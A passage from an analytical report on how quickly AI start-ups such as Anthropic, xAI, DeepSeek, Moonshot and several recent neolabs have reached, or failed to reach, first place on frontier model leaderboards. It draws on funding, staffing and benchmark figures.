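By November the gap was apparently large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources gave no scores, so outsiders can't convert the gap into ECI points, but the models' results support the sources' claim. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased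 version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A newcomer can reach first place on a public leaderboard more easily if incumbents withhold their best models. Suppose every incumbent stopped releasing stronger models today but kept improving its internal ones by 14 points a year, the recent pace of the ECI record. A newcomer that was 14 points behind and improving equally fast would match the best public model after a year, but would still be 14 points, or a year, behind the best internal one.

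The score needed for first place falls this far only if all the leading companies withhold their best models. If Google or Meta, for example, keeps releasing its best models, a newcomer still has to beat those. A newcomer with a model as powerful as the withheld ones would also have to decide whether it was safe to release.

A company holding back a stronger model could retake first place by releasing it. If the company kept holding it back, the newcomer could lead for months without having caught up, so even a long stay in first place would no longer be good evidence of having the best model.

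## Newcomers that reached first place

Apart from OpenAI, only two start-ups, Anthropic and xAI, have held first place alone on an overall frontier leaderboard. Two Chinese companies have come close. DeepSeek tied for first, and Moonshot won on a specialised board. Several smaller firms have won single tests.

### OpenAI, before the leaderboards

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, when Google led AI research. One of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and supplied the computing power. OpenAI's GPT models used the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017.

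No ranking shows when OpenAI passed Google. The ECI begins with GPT-4. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) announced the addition of GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude to Arena in May 2023, when Arena was only weeks old and had about 13,000 votes. OpenAI took at most 87 months to reach first place, counting from its founding to the release of GPT-4, but it may well have been ahead since GPT-3 in 2020.

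Google also made things easier for OpenAI. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Anthropic

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic in early 2021. Dario had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic (2021) said in its first funding announcement that the team's earlier research included GPT-3 and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and compute. Anthropic therefore started with people who had helped build the leading model of the day and knew how to plan a larger one.

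Anthropic's first three funding rounds raised about $1.15 billion, which was little by later standards. The first brought in $124 million, which Anthropic planned to spend on research that needed a lot of computing. The second, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, raised $580 million in 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 staff. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed later that year. The third raised $450 million from investors including Google, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023), a notice from Orrick, the law firm that advised Anthropic. Amazon and Google promised several billion more before the end of 2023, so Google helped fund a newcomer that would later outrank it.

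Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus followed a year later and took the lead on the ECI, about 38 months after the company started. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reported that the model reached first place on Arena on 26 March 2024, in an update that added more than 70,000 votes. Sumability's *Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus Tops Chatbot Leaderboard, Edging Out OpenAI's GPT-4*, an automatic news summary, gives the scores as 1,253 for Claude 3 Opus and 1,251 for GPT-4. The two models were practically level, since a two-point lead on Arena means winning 50.3 of every 100 votes.

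GPT-4 had never lost first place on Arena before. Willison (2024) pointed out that the model was over a year old by then, and that everyone else had needed that year to catch up. On 11 April a new version of GPT-4 Turbo took first place back, according to ZDNET's *GPT-4 Turbo reclaims the 'best AI model' crown from Anthropic's Claude 3*. Anthropic had led for 16 days. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) noted that Anthropic's model was still ahead on long questions.

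Anthropic led the ECI again in the summer of 2024, but then not until June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had been first on a leading ranking for about a week when Claude Fable 5 overtook it, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 60 on the Intelligence Index, Opus 4.8 at 56, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55. Fable 5 was unavailable at the time because the US government had issued a directive to suspend access to it, but Anthropic also had the next best model.

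### xAI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and co-founded OpenAI, set up xAI in March 2023. Most of the other eleven founders had worked at Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. The company released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. In xAI's own tests, it scored well below GPT-4.

xAI then bought computing power on a scale that no start-up had attempted. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, and built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. By the company's account, it took 122 days to build the first part, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs (the chips that train AI models). Nvidia said that systems of this size usually take many months or years. xAI used Colossus to train Grok 3, and by the time it released the model it was already doubling the number of chips, according to Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as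 Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI*. Seitz (2025), in *The AI Arms Race*, called Colossus the largest GPU cluster in the world.

An early version of Grok 3 reached first place on Arena in February 2025, 23 months after xAI started. It scored 1,402 from 7,829 votes, and Google's best model was second with 1,385, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena*. The margin of error on Grok 3's score was about seven points either way, so the lead was probably not luck, especially since the audit of Arena found only one private xAI model in that period.

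Andrej Karpathy, a former research scientist at OpenAI, tried xAI's Grok 3 for about two hours and judged it roughly level with OpenAI's strongest models. In comments reproduced by Willison (2025), he called the speed unprecedented for a team that had started from scratch about a year earlier. But xAI was 23 months old and had released its first model 15 months before Grok 3. It still reached that level much faster than Anthropic did.

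Grok 3 held first place alone for about two weeks. In early March, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 entered the board in first place, and a newer version of Grok 3 tied with it overall, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ended the tie about three weeks later. Sharma (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump*, reported that it led both by 40 points, the largest jump in the board's history. Including ties, xAI held first place for about five weeks. Grok 3 never led the ECI, where OpenAI's o1 ranked first throughout.

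Since then xAI has come near the top several times without staying there. By estimates that Epoch AI labels speculative, Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 7.6 times as much computing to train as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored about three points higher on the ECI. In November 2025, a week after its very brief lead on Arena, Grok 4.1 was second with 1,481 points, and Musk predicted first place by January, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grok's 1481 ELO 'Not Bad For Now'*. By March, Grok 4.1 had fallen out of the top ten and its successor, Grok 4.20, had entered in seventh place, according to Arena.

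xAI did not lack resources during this decline. It raised $20 billion in January 2026, and SpaceX took it over in February. Basenor's *Is xAI Really 7 Months Behind?*, a post on a retailer's blog, values xAI at $250 billion within a combined company worth $1.25 trillion. The post also credits xAI with the equivalent of more than a million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about ten times what Colossus started with.

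In May 2026 Musk answered a critic of Grok by writing that xAI was only three years old, half the age of Anthropic and a quarter the age of OpenAI, in a post quoted by The American Bazaar (2026). These fractions somewhat understate xAI's relative age, which was nearly 60% of Anthropic's and about 30% of OpenAI's. xAI was about 38 months old, the same age as Anthropic when Claude 3 Opus took the lead on the ECI, so its youth is not much of an explanation.

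The company, by then called SpaceXAI, did improve that summer. In July it released Grok 4.5, which Musk compared to Anthropic's Opus models. The company said the model beat some rivals on speed, price and performance, but not their largest and newest models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The next day Musk called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). In August, Grok 4.6 tied Claude Opus 5 at 59 points on Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). That index covers tool use and multi-step tasks, so it is narrower than the Intelligence Index.

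On 10 November Musk said that the next model, Grok 4.8, would be "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, but that Grok 5 could overtake it within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The admission is more informative than the prediction, because it went against Musk's commercial interest and because the previous year's forecast of first place by January had failed.

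At the time, xAI's first lead looked more convincing than Anthropic's. xAI led Arena by 17 points, compared with Anthropic's two, and its lead lasted about as long, or longer if the shared first place counts. Yet Anthropic became a regular leader and xAI did not, so a newcomer's first lead is of little use in predicting whether it will return to the top.

### DeepSeek's tie

DeepSeek began in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng. High-Flyer funded it and had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own use. Unlike Anthropic and xAI, DeepSeek did not start with senior researchers from a leading American laboratory.

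DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached first place on Arena, in a limited sense. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reproduces the board of 24 January 2025, a few days after the model's release. With style control on, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Google Gemini model. Style control adjusts for answer length and formatting, so that ranking arguably better reflects the content of the answers. On the unadjusted board R1 was third, with 1,357 points, according to AI Code to Success, in *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI’s o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*.

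DeepSeek counts as a success only if shared first places and adjusted rankings are included. By that rule, it reached first place in 18 months, faster than xAI. But ties on Arena depend on the margins of error, which are widest when a model is new and has few votes, so a three-way tie in the first week is much weaker evidence than Grok 3's 17-point lead a month later.

DeepSeek attracted attention mostly because of its low training cost. The final stages of training used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours on a preliminary model, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours on R1. Including data preparation, this came to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes failed experiments, salaries and the cost of R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, so it does not show that a newcomer could reach the top for $294,000.

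By late June 2025, DeepSeek was still a strong competitor but had not taken the lead. Its best model was in a group tied for third on Arena, along with xAI's. It had 1,424 points to Google's 1,477, according to Cherry AI's copy of the board. On the ECI, an updated R1 had ranked seventh of 119 models when it came out in May, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*.

### Moonshot's win in web development

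Moonshot, also founded in March 2023, had been selling its Kimi chatbot for almost three years before it reached first place on an Arena board. On 16 July 2026 its new model, Kimi K3, topped Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website or application that users see. It had 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. A 48-point lead means winning about 57 of every 100 votes against Claude Fable 5, a large margin by the standards of these boards. Moonshot's previous model had ranked 18th on the same board.

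K3 placed much lower in the overall text ranking, entering in a tie for ninth, according to 0dev, a site that summarises AI news. 0dev's *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* reported that it was 11th by late July, with 1,485 points, and that Anthropic held the first six places. K3 still ranked level with GPT-5.6 Sol and above the standard version of Opus 4.8, a leading model only weeks earlier, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On the Intelligence Index, K3 was third, with 57 points.

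The press overstated this result. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said in its first line that America's commanding lead was gone. But Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed the strongest proprietary models overall, according to TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test*, and a month later the model was more than four months behind the leader on the ECI. Moonshot's rise from 18th to first on one board with a single new model is more interesting than the headline.

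According to Axios, Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distillation, saying they used millions of exchanges with American models as training data. If the accusation is correct, part of K3's ability came from the incumbents' models. K3 would still count as Moonshot's own model under the rule adopted here, but its success would be poor evidence that a newcomer could pass those incumbents on every kind of task.

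### First places on single tests

A company needs far less to win a single test. Poetiq, a six-person start-up, reached first place on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025 without training a model. The test is a set of abstract visual puzzles that are hard for AI systems because each one follows a new rule. Poetiq scored 54% on a partly private set of the puzzles, against about 45% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*. The company said the test's organisers had verified the result.

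Poetiq's software directed Google's Gemini 3 Pro to propose an answer, criticise it, improve it and check it before submitting. This cost about $30 a puzzle, compared with about $77 for Deep Think. It was an engineering achievement, but it does not count here as a newcomer's success because Poetiq depended on Google for the model. The 54% score also did not stay high for long, and by late November 2026 the best result on ARC-AGI-2 in Epoch AI's listing was 96%.

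The French company Mistral, founded in April 2023, reached first place in 21 months, about as quickly as xAI, but on a narrow test. In January 2025 its coding model Codestral tied for first with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model on Copilot Arena, where programmers vote on short code suggestions that appear as they type. Willison noted that on Aider Polyglot, which uses longer coding problems, Codestral scored 11%, against 62% for OpenAI's o1 and 48% for DeepSeek V3.

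At least one company said to have been founded in 2026 has already reported beating established rivals. Keenable's *Six young AI startups now post narrow, measurable wins over established rivals*, an automatically generated survey from August 2026, lists Hark, which makes an agent that operates a web browser. Hark reported a score of 97.7 on a browser-use test, compared with 92.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 84.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the scores are percentages of tasks completed, Hark's agent failed about a third as often as GPT-5.4.

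Hark's result is not a first place in any useful sense. Hark ran or supplied the comparison itself, and Keenable found no fully independent test for any of the six companies. The comparison left out stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic had by the date of the survey. It is also unclear from the survey whether Hark trained the model its agent uses. If it didn't, the result belongs in the same category as Poetiq's.

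The other five companies in the survey are older, and most of their results are not claims to first place. Liquid AI, for example, claimed a 3.7-fold speed advantage. Poolside beat a DeepSeek model that was not leading the field. No company founded in 2026 appears in any of the Arena, ECI or Intelligence Index standings described so far.

### How long it took

| Company | Founded | First place | Months from founding | How long it lasted |
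|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | ECI, March 2023 (GPT-4) | 87 at most | 352 days |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | ECI, February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) | about 38 | 40 days |
| xAI | March 2023 | Arena text, February 2025 (Grok 3) | 23 | 2 weeks alone, 5 with ties |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Arena with style control, January 2025 (R1), tied | 18 | not known |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Arena front-end code, July 2026 (Kimi K3) | 40 | at least a week |

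A company founded in January 2026 would reach first place in December 2027 at xAI's pace and in March 2029 at Anthropic's. To get there by the end of 2027, a newcomer would therefore have to match or beat xAI, the fastest clear success so far. At DeepSeek's pace the date would be July 2027, but DeepSeek only tied for first, on an adjusted ranking.

So it is too early to be very disappointed that no company founded in 2026 has reached the top. At eleven months old, Anthropic and xAI both had talented founders, but Anthropic had no public model and xAI had only Grok-1.

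### What the successes share

Anthropic and xAI started with people who had built large models at an incumbent. This saves time, because much of the knowledge is practical and never appears in papers. An experienced team knows which experiments are worth running and what tends to go wrong in a long training run. OpenAI also recruited from the company it later overtook, though in 2015 nobody had experience building large language models.

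xAI and Anthropic both had unusual access to computing power for companies their age. xAI is the clearer example, since it built one of the world's largest clusters and took first place with the next model it trained there. Anthropic spent much less, but frontier models were much cheaper to train at the time.

Anthropic and xAI both had a smaller gap to close than a newcomer has now. The top score on the ECI did not rise in the 352 days after GPT-4 came out, so Anthropic had a fixed score to beat. xAI started in the same month that GPT-4 came out, so it benefited from the same pause. The top score began rising faster with reasoning models in September 2024, only five months before Grok 3. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, it would rise by about 27 points in the 23 months that xAI needed to reach first place.

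Two or three cases are too few to show which of these three factors mattered. If experienced founders were all a company needed, Anthropic and xAI would still have had large amounts of compute, because investors fund experienced founders. The history would look the same if compute were decisive and founders mattered only because they could raise the money for it. Separating the two explanations would require several companies with strong teams and little compute, and several with weak teams and a lot of compute.

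DeepSeek tied for first place without a senior team from an American frontier laboratory, so that background is probably not essential for getting close. Compute doesn't fully determine the outcome. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used less than a hundredth of the compute that went into Grok 4, yet it scored only about a point lower on the ECI. However, it came out four months after Grok 4, when the same score was easier to reach, and neither model was in first place.

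xAI's own history is the best evidence that money and chips are not enough. Its computing power grew about tenfold after Colossus opened, and its position got worse. But its rivals were expanding too, so its share of the world's AI computing may not have grown nearly as much. Several of its founders had also left, and the target was moving faster. With so many changes at once, even a single company's rise and decline has several plausible explanations.

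These cases are all winners or near-winners. Other start-ups had well-known founders and billions of dollars but never led an overall ranking. If there are many of them, experience and early money are more a requirement for competing than an explanation of who wins.

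## Newcomers that have not reached first place

Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot started between 2019 and 2023, and each has reached or shared a first place of some kind. At least eleven other companies founded in that period also set out to train leading general-purpose models, but none has led an overall leaderboard.

| Company | Founded | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | Sells models to businesses |
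| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | Moved from large models to software for companies and governments |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 2019 | Still trains general models |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Google hired its founders in August 2024 |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Still trains general models |
| Inflection | 2022 | Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team in June 2024 |
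| Reka | 2022 | Makes smaller models that handle images and video as well as text |
| Mistral | 2023 | Still trains general models |
| 01.AI | 2023 | Stopped training very large models by early 2025 |
| Baichuan | 2023 | Turned to medical AI |

Even this list flatters newcomers, because it leaves out companies so small or short-lived that hardly anyone wrote about them.

Several of these companies had founders as distinguished as Anthropic's. Eight Google researchers wrote the 2017 paper on the transformer, and four of them co-founded companies in the table: Aidan Gomez at Cohere, Noam Shazeer at Character.AI, and Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar at Adept. None of those companies has reached first place. This matters for the newest start-ups, whose main asset is usually a famous founding team.

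### Teams hired away

Inflection looked like one of the strongest challengers of 2023. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started it in early 2022 with DeepMind researcher Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. It raised $225 million that year and $1.3 billion in June 2023, from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. It planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. Its product was Pi, a chatbot for friendly everyday conversation.

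On 7 March 2024 Inflection announced Inflection-2.5. By the company's own tests, the model reached 94% of GPT-4's average score and needed only 40% of the compute to train. That was a good result for a two-year-old company, but GPT-4 was almost a year old and had just been passed by Claude 3 Opus, which took first place on Arena later that month. On 19 March Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 or so employees, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to the models. The remaining company turned to software for businesses.

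Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, more than Anthropic's first three rounds combined, so early funding does not explain why Anthropic succeeded and Inflection did not. Later funding might, because Amazon and Google promised Anthropic several billion dollars more during 2023, while Inflection had a free chatbot, little revenue and an expensive next model to pay for.

Adept took a narrower approach to reaching the front, aiming to build a model that could operate any software on a user's behalf. David Luan, a former vice-president of engineering at OpenAI, started the company in 2022 with Vaswani, Parmar and others. It raised $65 million that year and $350 million in March 2023, by which time Vaswani and Parmar had left to start Essential AI. In January 2024 Adept described its Fuyu-Heavy as the third most capable model for combined text and images, behind GPT-4V and Gemini Ultra. Five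 months later Amazon hired Luan and part of the team and licensed the technology. Adept said that continuing to build its own general models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money.

Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters, removed an entrant and strengthened Google. Character.AI's founders returned to Google that August, and Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence. One founder, Noam Shazeer, became a technical leader of Gemini, which took first place on both the ECI and Arena the following spring.

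These three teams broke up when their companies were between two and three years old. xAI first led at 23 months and Anthropic at about 38, so a newcomer is most exposed to such offers at the age when it might take the lead. The departures show that a team close to the front may find it easier to join an incumbent than to pay for another attempt, but they don't prove that these teams could not have built a leading model.

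Radical Ventures, an investment firm, considers this sort of deal the normal outcome for a neolab, a research-led start-up with very large early funding. It says the number of possible buyers is shrinking because most large technology companies have already chosen their partners. Radical's assessment is more credible than the usual investor's optimism because the firm makes its money from such companies and still expects most of them to miss the frontier.

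Younger companies have also begun losing co-founders to larger ones. Daniel Gross, a co-founder and then chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy the whole company. Thinking Machines Lab lost one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, to Meta in October 2025 and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. Both companies survived these losses.

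### Mistral and other companies that kept going

Mistral got close to the frontier faster than any other company in the table. Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta, started it in Paris in April 2023 and raised €105 million within about two months. Their first model, Mistral 7B, came out in September and beat a Meta model almost twice its size. By December the company had a model that roughly matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. In February 2024, ten months after its founding, Mistral said its new model, Mistral Large, was second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API.

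Mistral chose the benchmarks for that ranking, which lasted about a week, until Anthropic released Claude 3. Mistral never got that close to the top again. In August 2026 its highest-scoring model on the ECI was 17 months behind the leader, the longest lag of the eleven companies compared.

Mistral has survived anyway. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as the main investor, and it sells models that European customers can run under their own control. In July 2026 it expanded its partnership with Microsoft to supply models in Europe, according to NVIDIA. It released a newer flagship, Mistral Large 4, after the August comparison. In a test of writing faster code for GPUs, Mistral Large 4 solved an average of 50 out of 69 tasks, compared with 63 for GPT-6 Astra and 54 for Thinking Machines Lab's own model. Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of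 Mistral, published these figures in its announcement *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

Survival is therefore weak evidence that a company is catching up. Mistral stayed in business while well behind because it found customers who wanted something other than the best model. Z.ai was much closer, nine months behind in August, but it had never led either. Unlike Inflection, both could still reach first place, but neither's record suggests that it will do so soon.

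### Companies that chose narrower products

Cohere chose early to build models for businesses while OpenAI pursued consumers, according to Radical, one of Cohere's investors. Its Command R+ still reached sixth place on Arena in April 2024. 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee started in Beijing, also reached sixth place, in October 2024, with a model called Yi-Lightning. About three months later, it had given up training the largest models as too expensive and was moving staff from that work into a joint laboratory with Alibaba.

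Some companies that no longer compete to make the most intelligent model now rank well on speed or price. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Cohere's Command A+ as the second quickest model to start answering, at 0.41 seconds. Mistral and Cohere made the two cheapest models. Mercury 2, from the neolab Inception Labs, produced text the fastest, at 939 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. The four most intelligent models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

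Specialised firms also have their own rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a Decision Index for models that make a choice and state how confident they are in it. A right answer scores above 50 out of 100 and a wrong one below 50, and confidence raises the score only when the answer is right. In November, small companies took the first three places among such models: Nace AI and Fastino Labs with 73 points each, and Baseten with 72. These models are not built for the tasks in the Intelligence Index and would not come near the top of it.

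A narrow product does not always protect a start-up from incumbents. Radical gives the example of Magic and Poolside, which specialised in coding models but fell behind OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Coding turned out to be one of the skills general models learned best.

### The companies founded since 2024

By Radical's count, investors have still put over $40 billion into more than 40 neolabs, although only about $15 billion of that went to companies pursuing general intelligence. Many of the 40 therefore aren't entrants in the sense used here. Eight neolabs in North America and Europe have each raised at least $1 billion in a single round since the start of 2025.

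*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, covers the six best known of these newcomers. The table updates its figures to the start of December 2026.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | Staff | Public models | Best Intelligence Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | about $4.6 billion | about 230 | Beam 1.0 | 30 (probably on the version before late October) |
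| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | about $8 billion | about 50 | None | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | at least $2 billion | not known | Inkling and Inkling 2 series | 31 (probably on the current version) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | $1.1 billion | not known | None by October | None |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | $1.03 billion | not known | None by October | None |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | 43 | None | None |

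Together the six have raised about $18 billion, and two of them have released a general-purpose model. Only Discovery Loop was founded after 2025. Ineffable and AMI Labs were founded at most a few months too early, and both would qualify if they were dated from their first big funding rounds, in the spring of 2026.

Investors could fund rounds this large even if they thought success was unlikely. Radical reasons that one company that reaches the frontier could pay for all the others in a portfolio. Suppose a successful newcomer would be worth $500 billion and a failed one nothing. Then a 1% chance of success is worth $5 billion, close to the $5.1 billion at which investors valued Ineffable in April 2026. Investors also allow for a profitable sale to a larger company, which would justify the same price at an even lower chance of reaching the top.

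### Thinking Machines and Reflection

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, according to 董's Chinese news report *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*. The company released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, about 17 months after it started, while xAI took eight months to release Grok-1.

Inkling was the best open-weight model from an American company when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). It scored 41 on the firm's Intelligence Index, 13th of roughly a hundred models. By October its score was 25. Artificial Analysis' current list of releases shows Inkling at 12 but doesn't name the version of the index. The model had not changed, but the firm had replaced many of the tests with harder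 ones. The October overhaul widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader from three points to 12, according to Artificial Analysis.

Thinking Machines has improved since. At the end of July it released Inkling-Small, which did about as well as Inkling at a quarter of the size, and on 5 November it released Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31. The company did not say which version of the index this score was from, but it was probably the new one, which had come out nine days earlier. The company described the score as far above those of its earlier models, which fits a rise from 12 better than a rise from 25 or 26. If the rise was from 12, it is the clearest progress by any of the six companies. Twelve days later, GPT-6.2 Astra was in second place with 62, twice the score of Inkling 2 Small.

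The gap is much smaller on some individual tests. Inkling 2 Small scored 25.4% on FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code changes, compared with 28.5% for a DeepSeek model and 17.3% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. But it scored only 5.7% on a set of scientific research tasks, less than half of DeepSeek's 12.9%. Thinking Machines ran this comparison, mainly against open-weight models. The company has joined the second group within two years, as Mistral did, but is still a long way from leading.

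Thinking Machines Lab may not be trying to lead yet. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was focusing on models that customers can adapt to their own needs rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. It openly acknowledged that Inkling was not the best model available (Constantin, *Thinking Machines Inkling*, 2026). But it was also training more powerful successors, and it now puts its Intelligence Index score near the top of its announcements. Its most recent release, Inkling 2 Mini, runs on a laptop and leads open-weight models of under 100 billion parameters on two benchmarks (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini*, 2026).

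Thinking Machines Lab has not reached first place, but investors seem content. It was in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. In January 2027 it will be as old as xAI was when xAI first led Arena. To lead Arena by then, it would need a much larger jump than its last one.

Reflection AI is a clearer case of a company that has tried and so far fallen short. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both from Google DeepMind, founded it in March 2024 to build coding agents. In October 2025 they raised $2 billion and announced a new goal of building open-weight models at the frontier. According to FutureSearch, the staff then grew from about 60 to about 230 within a year. The first resulting model, Beam 1.0, came out on 16 October 2026 and scored 30 on the Intelligence Index.

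FutureSearch compares Beam's score of 30 with a score of 54 for fifth place, but the two numbers may come from different versions of the index. GPT-6 Astra shared first place in September with 53 points, so 54 looks too high for fifth place a few weeks later. A fifth-place score of 54 fits the late-October version, in which the top three models scored 58, 57 and 55. Either way, Beam was more than 20 points behind the leader. The one-point difference between Beam and Inkling 2 Small is weak evidence that either model is better, because their scores may also come from different versions.

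Reflection is now 33 months old, while xAI took 23 months to reach first place. It would be fairer to count from Reflection's change of plan, only 14 months ago. Since then it has had time to show that it can build a general model, but perhaps not to build several and learn from each, as Anthropic and xAI did before they led.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has had time and money, but outsiders still cannot judge it because it has released no model, product or paper. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (NVIDIA, 2026).

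SSI's total of about $8 billion is FutureSearch's sum of three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. Nvidia confirmed a substantial investment but gave no figure, and the $5 billion comes from unnamed sources quoted by Reuters and Bloomberg, according to *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites the data firm PitchBook for a total of more than $7 billion. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), gives $7 billion as the amount before Nvidia invested, which would bring the total to about $12 billion. The three rounds are easier to trace, so $8 billion is the better estimate. Estimates of SSI's staff range from 33 people on LinkedIn in July to about 50.

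In July the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI would launch a model in August. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a launch could be near. SSI had not launched a model by 25 November, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*.

Nvidia's investment in SSI, made after a rare look at its research, is the best argument that the company has something valuable. But Nvidia also supplies the chips that SSI will use, so it benefits from SSI's growth even if the research fails. Sutskever said at the time that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", which implies that its largest training runs were still to come.

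SSI has not released a model, so it has not tried and failed to reach first place. But never releasing a model keeps a company from leading public leaderboards just as releasing a poor one does. If SSI built an excellent system and kept it private, that would show that a small, young team could reach the frontier, but the rankings would not change.

### Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs

Two companies are working on systems that today's rankings would hardly measure. David Silver, who led research on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in late 2025. The company wants its systems to learn mostly from their own experience rather than human text. By October 2026 it had released no models, papers or products, according to FutureSearch. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs at about the same time. He doubts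 that language models can ever reach human-level intelligence, and AMI builds "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change. It had no public model by October either.

An early success at AMI might be a robot that handles unfamiliar objects or a program that predicts what happens next in a video. Neither would receive a score on Arena's text board or the Intelligence Index, so the lack of scores is almost no evidence of whether the research is going well. To lead those rankings, the company would have to turn its research into a general assistant that writes and codes better than the incumbents' models, which is a second large project.

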